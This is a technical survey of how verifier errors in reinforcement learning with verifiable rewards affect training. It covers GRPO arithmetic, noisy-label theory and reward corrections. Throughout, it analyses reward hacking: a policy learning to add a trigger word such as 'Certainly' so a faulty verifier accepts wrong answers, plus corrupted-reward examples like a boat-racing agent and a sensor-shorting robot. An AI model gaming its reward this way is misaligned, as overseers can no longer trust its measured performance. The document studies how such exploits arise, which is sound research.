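# Random and systematic verifier errors in reinforcement learning, and which false positives a model learns to exploit

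## How automatic verifiers train a model, and how they err

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker called the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the accepted attempts more probable. The name comes from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, most open reasoning models now use RLVR.

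In mathematics, the verifier is usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. In programming, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs. When neither works, developers ask another language model, called a judge, whether the response is right. All three kinds of verifier make mistakes. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests omit. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. Because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier rewards, these mistakes can affect its behavior. How they do so depends on how the training algorithm uses each verdict.

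### One training step

Researchers call the model under training the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. Each training step samples a group of rollouts for a prompt, gives each a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if the verifier rejects it, compares the rewards within the group, and adjusts the policy's parameters.

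The usual rule for the comparison is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to algorithms that train a second large model to estimate a baseline. GRPO takes its baseline from the group itself. Every rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

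Training makes every token (a word or word fragment) in a rollout more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses decimal arithmetic for its experiments. In an example from this task, the prompt asks for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Suppose that the model produces four rollouts, of which A and B reach 79.637, C ends at −33.054 and D ends at 80.637. A perfect verifier assigns them the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +1, and C and D each have −1.

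Now let the verifier make one mistake. If it accepts C, a false positive, the rewards become 1, 1, 1, 0. The mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43. If instead it rejects B, a false negative, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and the same standard deviation of 0.43. Either way, all four advantages change:

| Rollout | No error | C wrongly accepted | B wrongly rejected |
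|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| B (right) | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| C (wrong) | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

The false positive gives C the same credit as A and B, reduces the credit for A and B by about two fifths, and puts the whole penalty on D. The false negative penalizes B as much as the two wrong rollouts, reduces the penalty on those two, and gives all the credit to A.

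*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a compact formula for the resulting update. Each rollout has a direction in the model's parameter space that makes the rollout more probable. With 0 or 1 rewards, the GRPO update is the average direction of the accepted rollouts minus the average direction of the rejected ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the verifier accepts k of G rollouts, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. In the example, one wrong verdict shrinks this multiplier only from 0.50 to 0.43. It mainly changes the update's direction, because it puts a rollout in the wrong average.

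When all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. Such groups are common. If the policy has a chance p of acceptance on a prompt, a group of size G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 41% when p is 0.2 and G is 4. Bay and Yearick calculate a rate of 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with measured success rates. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with mixed verdicts. Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that many versions of GRPO also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which can still change the parameters when every advantage is zero.

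Verifier errors can therefore create or remove updates as well as alter them. If all four rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one, a group that should have produced no update gives that rollout an advantage of +1.73. If only one rollout is right and the verifier rejects it, the group loses its only useful signal. If all four are wrong and the verifier accepts them all, there is no reward-driven update, just as there would be none if all four were right and accepted.

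### True reward, verifier reward and error rates

The true reward is the reward that a perfect verifier would give, and the verifier reward is what the actual verifier gives. Training optimizes only the verifier reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines the objective of RLVR as the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over prompts. Leaving aside false negatives for simplicity, this is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The objective does not distinguish between the two. A policy that answers correctly 60% of the time and never has a wrong answer accepted gets the same verifier reward as a policy that answers correctly 20% of the time and has a wrong answer accepted another 40% of the time.

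The gap does not show up in the training data either. Moya and colleagues prove that the full record of a run, including every prompt, rollout, verdict, probability and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. An algorithm therefore cannot detect false positives from this record alone, however much data it contains, and needs outside information about correctness. This is one reason so much experimental work uses simple tasks such as decimal sums, where an exact verifier exists and researchers can measure the true reward alongside the reward used in training.

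Two rates describe a verifier's mistakes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses that it rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts are right and 80 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 16 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its FPR is 8/80, or 10%, and its FNR is 4/20, or 20%. The mean true reward is 0.20, and the mean verifier reward is 0.24. A third of the accepted rollouts are wrong, despite the 10% FPR, because there are four times as many wrong rollouts as right ones.

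Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, is often used to combine both rates into a single number. It equals 1 − FPR − FNR, which is the chance that a right response passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. In this example, J is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. In *Rate or Fate?*, whose theory of learning under noise depends on J, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier with J = 1 as perfect. At J = 0, it accepts right and wrong responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. Below zero, it accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

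### Random and systematic errors

J summarizes how often a verifier errs on a particular set of responses, but not which responses it gets wrong. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, its probability does not depend on the prompt or on anything else about the response. They call it systematic if its probability does depend on them. The FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training under random error, but can change under systematic error because the policy can change how often it produces the responses that the verifier gets wrong.

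Two different verifiers could grade the same sum. The first compares the answer with 79.637, then reverses its verdict in a random 5% of cases. Its FPR and FNR are both 5%, so J is 0.90. The second makes no random errors and accepts every right answer, but it also accepts any response that contains the word "Certainly", whatever number follows. If one in twenty wrong rollouts contains that word at the start of training, the second verifier starts with an FPR of 5%, an FNR of zero and a J of 0.95, so it looks better than the first on these figures.

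Under chance reversals, a response that ends in 79.637 earns 0.95 on average and any other response earns 0.05. Wording, length and layout don't change those averages, so the policy can raise its expected reward only by getting the sum right more often. A wrong answer that passes by chance does become more probable in that step, but similar answers fail in most other steps, and the effects largely cancel. The keyword verifier gives a reward of 1 to every wrong response that contains "Certainly", so no failures offset the gain in probability. If the policy learns to open every response with that word, the FPR rises from 5% to 100% and J falls from 0.95 to zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

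The trigger of a systematic error is the property of a response that causes the error. The word "Certainly" triggers the error on nearly any prompt, so it is an input-independent exploit. Other triggers depend on the question. Egashira and colleagues also study verifiers that accept a wrong answer if it is close enough to the right one. With a tolerance of 10%, such a verifier would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 for the sum above. The policy still has to do much of the arithmetic to benefit from that error.

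A systematic false positive does this kind of harm only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any response containing "python", but the FPR stayed at zero for the whole run because the instruction-tuned model they were training (a small model already taught to follow requests) never wrote the word.

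### What the policy can learn from an error

It also matters how long an error persists and what it depends on. Chance reversals of the verdict are drawn anew for each rollout, so the policy can neither trigger nor avoid them, except by changing how often it is right. They are convenient for theory and easy to simulate, but Zhu and Kang (2026) object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that they misrepresent practice, where verifiers are typically deterministic programs that give the same response the same verdict every time.

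Zhu and Kang separate mistakes in the checking procedure from mistakes in the answer key. A wrong key causes the same error every time its prompt comes up. If the key for the sum above gave −33.054, rollouts A and B would fail and C would pass, with an advantage of +1.73. This error is systematic under Egashira and colleagues' definition because it depends on the prompt. The policy could learn the false answer to that sum if it ever sampled it, but this would not teach it an answer, wording or format that earns reward on other prompts.

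There is an exception when the wrong keys follow a pattern in the policy's own errors. Zhu and Kang took most of their wrong keys from mistaken answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained, so the policy would be rewarded for errors it was already inclined to make. They also tried keys drawn at random from the integers 1 to 1,000, which a policy can match mostly by luck.

A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's errors across many prompts at once when those errors depend on a feature of the response. If a feature triggers false positives on many prompts, the policy can earn more reward by producing it more often. If a checker instead produces false negatives by rejecting correct answers in a certain notation, correct answers in another notation still earn the reward, and training shifts the policy toward them. This shift requires some variety in the group, because if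 every correct rollout uses the rejected notation, every reward is zero and there are no differences in reward to learn from.

Real verifier errors are not always clearly random or systematic. Xin sampled eight rollouts for each of 24,998 mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured how strongly verifier errors were correlated within each group of eight. The correlation was 0.53, where independent errors would give zero. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), the eight verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Rollouts for the same prompt tend to give answers in the same form, so a checker that misreads one square root is likely to misread the others. The correlation reached 0.69 for answers with square roots and was close to zero for answers with units. Xin cautions that shared difficulty may account for part of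 the correlation, since hard and easy prompts can have different error rates even if errors are independent within each prompt. Even so, the result does not fit well with a model in which every rollout has the same, independent chance of error.

Researchers disagree about what such errors do to the trained model. Rad and colleagues argue that, as long as J stays above zero, errors mainly change how fast the policy learns and don't reduce its final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues argue that if false positives are triggered by a pattern the model can learn, the true reward can stall below its normal level or fall during training, even when the verifier's initial error rate is low. Zhu and Kang argue that wrong answer keys do lasting damage even without such a trigger. They found that accuracy was 8–10% lower after training only on wrong keys than after training on clean data.

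## What the theory of mislabelled data predicts, and where it stops applying

Much of the argument about verifier errors draws on older work on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate. The tolerable share depends on what determines which labels are wrong, and falls from almost half to a few percent as the errors become more systematic.

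### Four kinds of label error

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random flips, in which every training label has the same probability η of being reversed. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, describes this as the simplest type of white label noise. A learner can tolerate any η below one half by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of them. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of inputs disagrees with η + ε(1 − 2η), so the noise shrinks the gap between the two rules from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Learning takes about 1.6 times as many examples at η = 10% as without noise, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. *Randomized Hypotheses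 and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves this scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for any set of candidate rules of limited complexity.

Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the flip rate depend on the true label. Suppose that 60% of positive examples carry a negative label and 10% of negative examples carry a positive one. Counting disagreements now fails, because a rule that calls everything negative agrees with most labels in both classes. Positive examples still carry a positive label more often than negative examples do, however, and a learner that knows both rates can use the difference. Write ρ₊ and ρ₋ for the rates at which positive and negative labels flip, and ℓ for the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. For an example with a positive label, the learner substitutes

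corrected loss = [(1 − ρ₋) × ℓ(positive) − ρ₊ × ℓ(negative)] ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

and for a negative label it uses the mirror image. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. The divisor, 0.3 in this example, is Youden's J.

Under bounded noise, or Massart noise, the flip rate can vary between inputs and is unknown to the learner, but it stays below a ceiling that is less than one half. Most labels at any given input are still right, so the correct rule remains the best fit, and the learner needs about as many examples as if every label flipped at the ceiling rate. The difficulty is computational, because the corrected loss would need a separate flip rate for every input. For linear classifiers, the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for every distribution of inputs (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) reduces the error only to about the ceiling,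 even if most inputs have far less noise.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) lets an adversary replace a share β of the examples with anything. Take two candidate rules that differ on a share ε of inputs. The adversary puts all its examples in that region and labels them by the wrong rule. Unaltered examples from the region make up (1 − β)ε of the data, and the adversary's make up β. When these are equal, at β = ε/(1 + ε), the data look the same whichever rule is correct, so no learner can tell which one is. For a target error of 5%, the limit is 4.8% of examples, whereas random flips can affect almost half. For one family of rules, *Randomized Hypotheses* raises the limit to nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1%, by letting the learner use randomness.

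Learning tolerates fewer errors when they depend on the input. Random flips make all candidate rules harder to tell apart in the same way, and more data makes up for this. Errors that depend on the input can be concentrated where the candidate rules disagree, so that more data repeats the misleading evidence instead of averaging it out.

By these definitions, the verifier that accepts any response containing "Certainly" makes a severe kind of error. It accepts every wrong response containing that word, so the flip rate on those responses is 100%, which exceeds any ceiling under one half. Its initial FPR of 5% would be trivial if the errors were random flips. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes natural errors of the same kind in ordinary test suites, which accept certain wrong programs every time. Only the malicious model covers such errors. Even under that model,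 a classifier with enough data can keep its error to a small multiple of β.

### From labels to rewards

A verdict can be treated as a noisy label on a rollout. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, which is also its expected true reward, then

expected verifier reward = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + J × p

With the earlier figures of a 10% FPR, a 20% FNR and 20 correct rollouts in 100, this gives 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.24.

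Under random error the FPR is constant, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this is exact for the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In standard GRPO the multiplier is J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the verifier rewards. With the error rates above, the multiplier is 0.66 on a prompt that the policy solves 20% of the time but 0.31 on one that it solves 2% of the time, because most of the variation in verifier rewards on a hard prompt comes from the errors. Noise therefore weakens GRPO's training signal most on problems that the policy rarely solves.

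As long as J is positive, the expected update keeps its direction, and Rad and colleagues use dynamics of this kind to argue that noise mainly changes the speed of learning. But El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when training includes a fixed penalty for drifting from a reference model, the policy ends up better than the reference model but falls short of the noise-free result, however long training continues. This is because noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also reports an accuracy gap that persisted even with substantially more rollouts per prompt. Its experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with injected false positives and false negatives.

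### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, rewards can be corrected in the same way as the loss. Wang, Liu and Li introduced this correction to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), before RLVR existed. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix C, whose entries give the probability of observing each reward level for each true level. Multiplying the vector of possible rewards by the inverse of C gives surrogate rewards that equal the true rewards on average. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still converges to the optimal policy with these surrogate rewards. A phased version of Q-learning needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples. With two reward levels, det(C) is J, so for symmetric flips this factor is again 1/(1 − 2η)².

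In the game CartPole, an agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. When noise turned 70% of these rewards into −1, a deep Q-learning agent scored 17 with the noisy rewards and 186 with surrogate rewards. Each extra step of balancing earned a noisy reward of −0.4 on average, so dropping the pole early gave a higher total. On five Atari games, surrogate rewards based on estimated error rates raised the average score by 85% at 10% noise and 81% at 30%, although the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262 at 30%. GRPO needs this correction less, because it already removes any constant shift in the rewards by subtracting the group mean.

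Wang and colleagues estimate C by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same state, treating the majority reward as the true one, and counting the rewards that differ from it. This works only if errors are drawn independently on each visit. A deterministic checker that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so the majority reward is wrong and the estimated error rate for that program is zero. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to noise strong enough to change which policy is optimal, but the noise in its model still depends only on the size of the true reward.

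Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two corrections for RLVR. The backward correction needs both error rates:

corrected reward = (verifier reward − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted rollout receives a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong response averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Both averages match the true reward, but individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks. If the FPR were 40% and the FNR 50%, the two rewards would be 6 and −4, and each verdict would cause a large policy update despite carrying very little information.

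The forward correction needs only the FNR. It gives an accepted rollout a weight equal to the FNR and a rejected rollout a weight of −(1 − FNR), here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70 for an incorrect one. These averages differ by J, so the expected update has the same direction as under a perfect verifier but is J times as large. Because the forward correction never divides by J, its weights stay small when the verifier is poor. Cai and colleagues found that it converged faster than the backward correction and remained stable under heavier noise. They estimate the FNR during training through appeals, in which a small language model rechecks some responses the rule-based checker rejected.

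GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an obstacle to both methods, because it cancels any change that only shifts and rescales the rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and corrected rewards of 1.29, 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 produce identical advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this step. El Mansouri and colleagues keep the backward formula but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors contributed:

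estimated true variance = variance of corrected rewards − [m × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR(1 − FPR)] ÷ J²

Here m is the mean corrected reward. In the running example, where a fifth of responses are right, the estimate is 0.372 − 0.212 = 0.16, which equals the true variance, 0.2 × 0.8. In a small group the estimate can be negative, so they impose a small positive minimum.

Dr. GRPO has no such divisor, so the correction divides every advantage by J. The FPR cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. For a plain gradient step, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the weight of the drift penalty by J. The correction restores the balance between reward and penalty, but it adds no information about which verdicts were wrong.

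### What the corrections achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues first tested their method by flipping correct verdicts at known rates. The table shows some of their final accuracies with Dr. GRPO, in percent. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model and task | FPR, FNR | No noise | Noise, uncorrected | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
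| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction helped in every row, but J alone does not explain the losses. On MATH, with the same error rates, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points to noise and Qwen3-4B lost 27. Llama-3.2-1B also did better with corrected noise than with no noise, which should not happen if the correction only gives an unbiased estimate of the clean gradient. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. The larger steps and weaker penalty may simply have suited this model better than the original settings. Gupta and Joshi also question the baseline, because the runs left out ratio clipping, the usual limit on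 how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected accuracy by about 6 points.

The error rates of real reward models (language models trained to score responses) have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, or about 1,494 in GSM8K, and created wrong answers for half of them by changing numbers in the correct ones. For code, they inserted bugs. By their own bound, this sample gives J to within about 18% to 24% for the two mathematics reward models, but the bound covers only sampling error. A reward model may accept a policy's own mistakes more or less often than it accepts edited answers, and the method uses one pair of error rates for all prompts throughout training.

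On GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, the correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 points. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. With standard GRPO, correcting the reward without changing the divisor lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model. El Mansouri and colleagues read this drop as evidence that the divisor must change too. But by their own algebra, correcting the reward alone should leave GRPO's advantages as they were and accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop more likely reflects variation between runs or some difference in set-up. The full correction gained 2.7 points in that comparison, which is less than the unexplained drop.

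Gupta and Joshi report results from Cai and colleagues that show a similar contrast between artificial and natural errors. When the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The format experiment is encouraging because its errors were not purely random. But they were false negatives, which a policy can avoid by writing its answers differently. The forward correction failed on the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang built from a model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either team's method against an exploitable false positive.

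These corrections are likely to fail in that case because they give every accepted rollout the same credit, whether it was accepted for a correct answer or for the word "Certainly". Even if the keyword verifier's initial FPR of 5% has been measured perfectly, the backward correction gives 1 to anything accepted and −0.05 to anything rejected, so using the keyword on a wrong answer gains slightly more reward than it would without the correction.

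### A policy chooses its own responses

A classifier has no influence over which inputs it receives, so the share of corrupted examples stays the same however it learns. A policy generates the responses that the verifier grades, and under systematic error this lets it shift the FPR and FNR. A small change in the policy then changes the expected verifier reward by

J × (change in p) + (1 − p) × (change in FPR) − p × (change in FNR)

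Under random error, only the J term remains. With the keyword verifier, a policy that answers 20% of prompts correctly can raise its mean verifier reward from 0.24 to 1 through the FPR term alone, by putting "Certainly" in every response. Training then increases the share of corrupted verdicts, whereas the malicious model fixes the adversary's share of the data in advance.

Because an error's effect depends on the policy, the error can also be harmless, as with the "python" trigger that one model never wrote. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* contrasts RLVR with supervised classification, where every wrong label affects training. In most RLVR algorithms, a wrong label matters only if the policy produces a rollout that matches it.

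*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of this problem. In its model, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. One example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that gets the maximum reading from its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits the sensor. For a language model, a finished response corresponds to a state. The confusion matrix does not show which particular responses have corrupted rewards.

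Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is the true reward an agent forgoes compared with one that knew the truth from the start. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Wang and colleagues reply that their positive results do not contradict this theorem, because those results assume errors that follow a fixed random pattern. Which result applies therefore depends on which assumption fits a given source of rewards.

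Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent move freely and stay where it likes, and making high true rewards common. Some environments still cause high regret for both an agent that maximizes observed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. With two corrupt states out of 1,000, the average regret per step can reach 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. Malicious errors in 0.2% of the examples would do a classifier little harm. The agent can lose almost all the available reward because it seeks out the state that looks best and stays there, and in the worst case that state is corrupt.

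The agent can again learn the true reward if it can check a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can recover the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, most of the observations must be right because at most q can be corrupt. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable showering is. Running the same deterministic checker again on the same response does not provide an independent view, but a careful human evaluation might.

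Everitt and colleagues also consider a quantilizing agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. With a suitable threshold, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))², where N is the number of states and q is the number of corrupt ones. For two corrupt states in 1,000 this is about 0.09, compared with the 0.999 above. Choosing randomly among actions instead of states does not offer the same protection, because the agent will keep ending up in a corrupt state if many actions lead to it. The bound also relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. That is doubtful for a decimal sum, which has one right answer and any number of wrong answers that could follow the word "Certainly".

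These worst-case theorems establish that a few corrupt states can ruin the performance of an agent that finds them, but the agents they describe explore thoroughly before settling on a policy. Training with GRPO starts from an existing language model, with its existing tendencies, and reinforces only responses that the model samples. The theorems don't establish which corrupt responses it will find.

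## The case that verifier errors only slow learning

The theorems of Everitt and colleagues describe the worst case, whereas Rad and colleagues calculate how GRPO proceeds on average when the language model already solves a prompt some of the time and the verifier makes random errors. They summarize their conclusion as "rate, not fate", and infer that training for longer can make up for an imperfect verifier if J is positive. They advise estimating J early, because more computation won't help if it is zero or negative.

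### A prompt as a choice among modes

A model's responses to the same prompt differ in wording but tend to follow a few recurring approaches, which Rad and colleagues call modes. For the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one mode might be correct arithmetic that gives 79.637, while another might contain a carrying error that gives 80.637. Rad and colleagues treat the prompt as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each mode is a machine, and each rollout is one pull. The policy has a score, or logit, for each mode, and the mode's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

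In the simplest case there is one right mode and one wrong mode. Let p now stand for the probability of the wrong mode, whereas in earlier formulas it stood for the probability of a right answer. The verifier accepts a rollout with probability

q(p) = (1 − FNR) − J × p

which falls from 1 − FNR when every answer is right to the FPR when every answer is wrong. A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has the standard deviation

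σ(p) = √(q(p) × (1 − q(p)))

In a large group, GRPO assigns a correct rollout an average advantage of J × p / σ(p) and an incorrect one an average advantage of −J × (1 − p) / σ(p). The gap is J/σ(p).

For the verifier with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, on a prompt that the policy solves 20% of the time, p is 0.8, q is 0.24 and σ is 0.43. Correct rollouts have an average advantage of +1.31 and incorrect ones −0.33, a gap of 1.64. With a perfect verifier, σ is 0.40 and the averages are +2.00 and −0.50, a gap of 2.50.

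The next step is to turn this gap into a change in the policy. With two modes, a single logit z controls the choice, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Making a wrong rollout more probable pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p, and making a right rollout more probable pushes it down in proportion to p. Weighting each push by its average advantage and by how often it occurs gives an expected change in z of

−η × p(1 − p) × J/σ(p)

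where η is now the learning rate. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again. The result is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

with time t measured in training steps.

Since p(1 − p) appears twice, learning is slow on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. With a perfect verifier, the speed is proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, so a prompt that the policy solves half the time improves about 46 times as fast as one that it solves 2% of the time. If the policy never solves the prompt, p is 1 and stays there, because there is no correct rollout to reinforce.

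### The direction and speed of learning

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, p falls toward zero and the policy learns the task. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way. If J is negative, p rises toward 1 and the policy unlearns whatever it could do. Rad and colleagues show that ratio clipping doesn't change this result when the steps are small. A penalty for drifting from a reference model instead holds p at a value between 0 and 1.

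The equation also gives the size of the delay. At the same p, learning with the imperfect verifier is slower than learning with a perfect one by the factor

σ(p) ÷ (J × √(p(1 − p)))

This is the inverse of El Mansouri and colleagues' multiplier for GRPO. In the example above, the inverse is about 1.5 at an accuracy of 20%, 1.4 at 50%, 2.1 at 90% and 5.8 at 99%. In total, starting from 20% accuracy, the policy takes 1.6 times as long to reach 90% as it would with a perfect verifier, three times as long to reach 99%, and about nine times as long to reach 99.9%.

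The delay keeps growing because of the false negatives. When a policy has nearly mastered a prompt, a perfect verifier gives almost every rollout the same reward, so the standard deviation of the rewards is tiny. Dividing by it magnifies the difference in advantage between the right answers and the few remaining wrong ones. A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers keeps the standard deviation near 0.4 however good the policy becomes. The share of wrong answers then eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, instead of 1/t² as with a perfect verifier. If the verifier makes only false positives, the 1/t² rate returns and the delay settles at a factor of 1/√J.

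In theory, training with random verifier errors reaches the same final accuracy as training without them, but it can take many times longer to get close. If the delay is long enough, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a less accurate model. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the budget is fixed.

### Why one mode takes all

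Real prompts have several right modes and several wrong ones. Let y be each right mode's share of the right answers, and let z now be each wrong mode's share of the wrong answers. The equation for p gains one more factor:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)² × (sum of y² + sum of z²)

The new factor is always positive, so it affects the speed of learning but not its direction. With one mode of each kind, the factor equals 2 instead of 1 because each mode now has its own logit. This difference only changes the unit of time.

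Within the right modes, competition follows a similar rule:

change in a mode's share = η × (J/σ(p)) × p(1 − p) × y × (y − sum of y²)

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the policy uses them for 60% and 40% of its right answers. The squares of these shares sum to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The first method's share is above 0.52, so it grows, while the second's is below 0.52, so it shrinks. This continues until the first method accounts for every right answer.

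This happens even though the verifier rewards both methods equally. Rollouts of either method earn the same average advantage, but the policy samples the first method one and a half times as often, so its logit rises one and a half times as much. Equal rises would have left the 60:40 split unchanged, because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The right mode that was most common at the start therefore comes to dominate, whether or not it is the clearest or most general method. The same mechanism penalizes the most common wrong mode the most, so the remaining wrong answers spread out evenly over many different mistakes.

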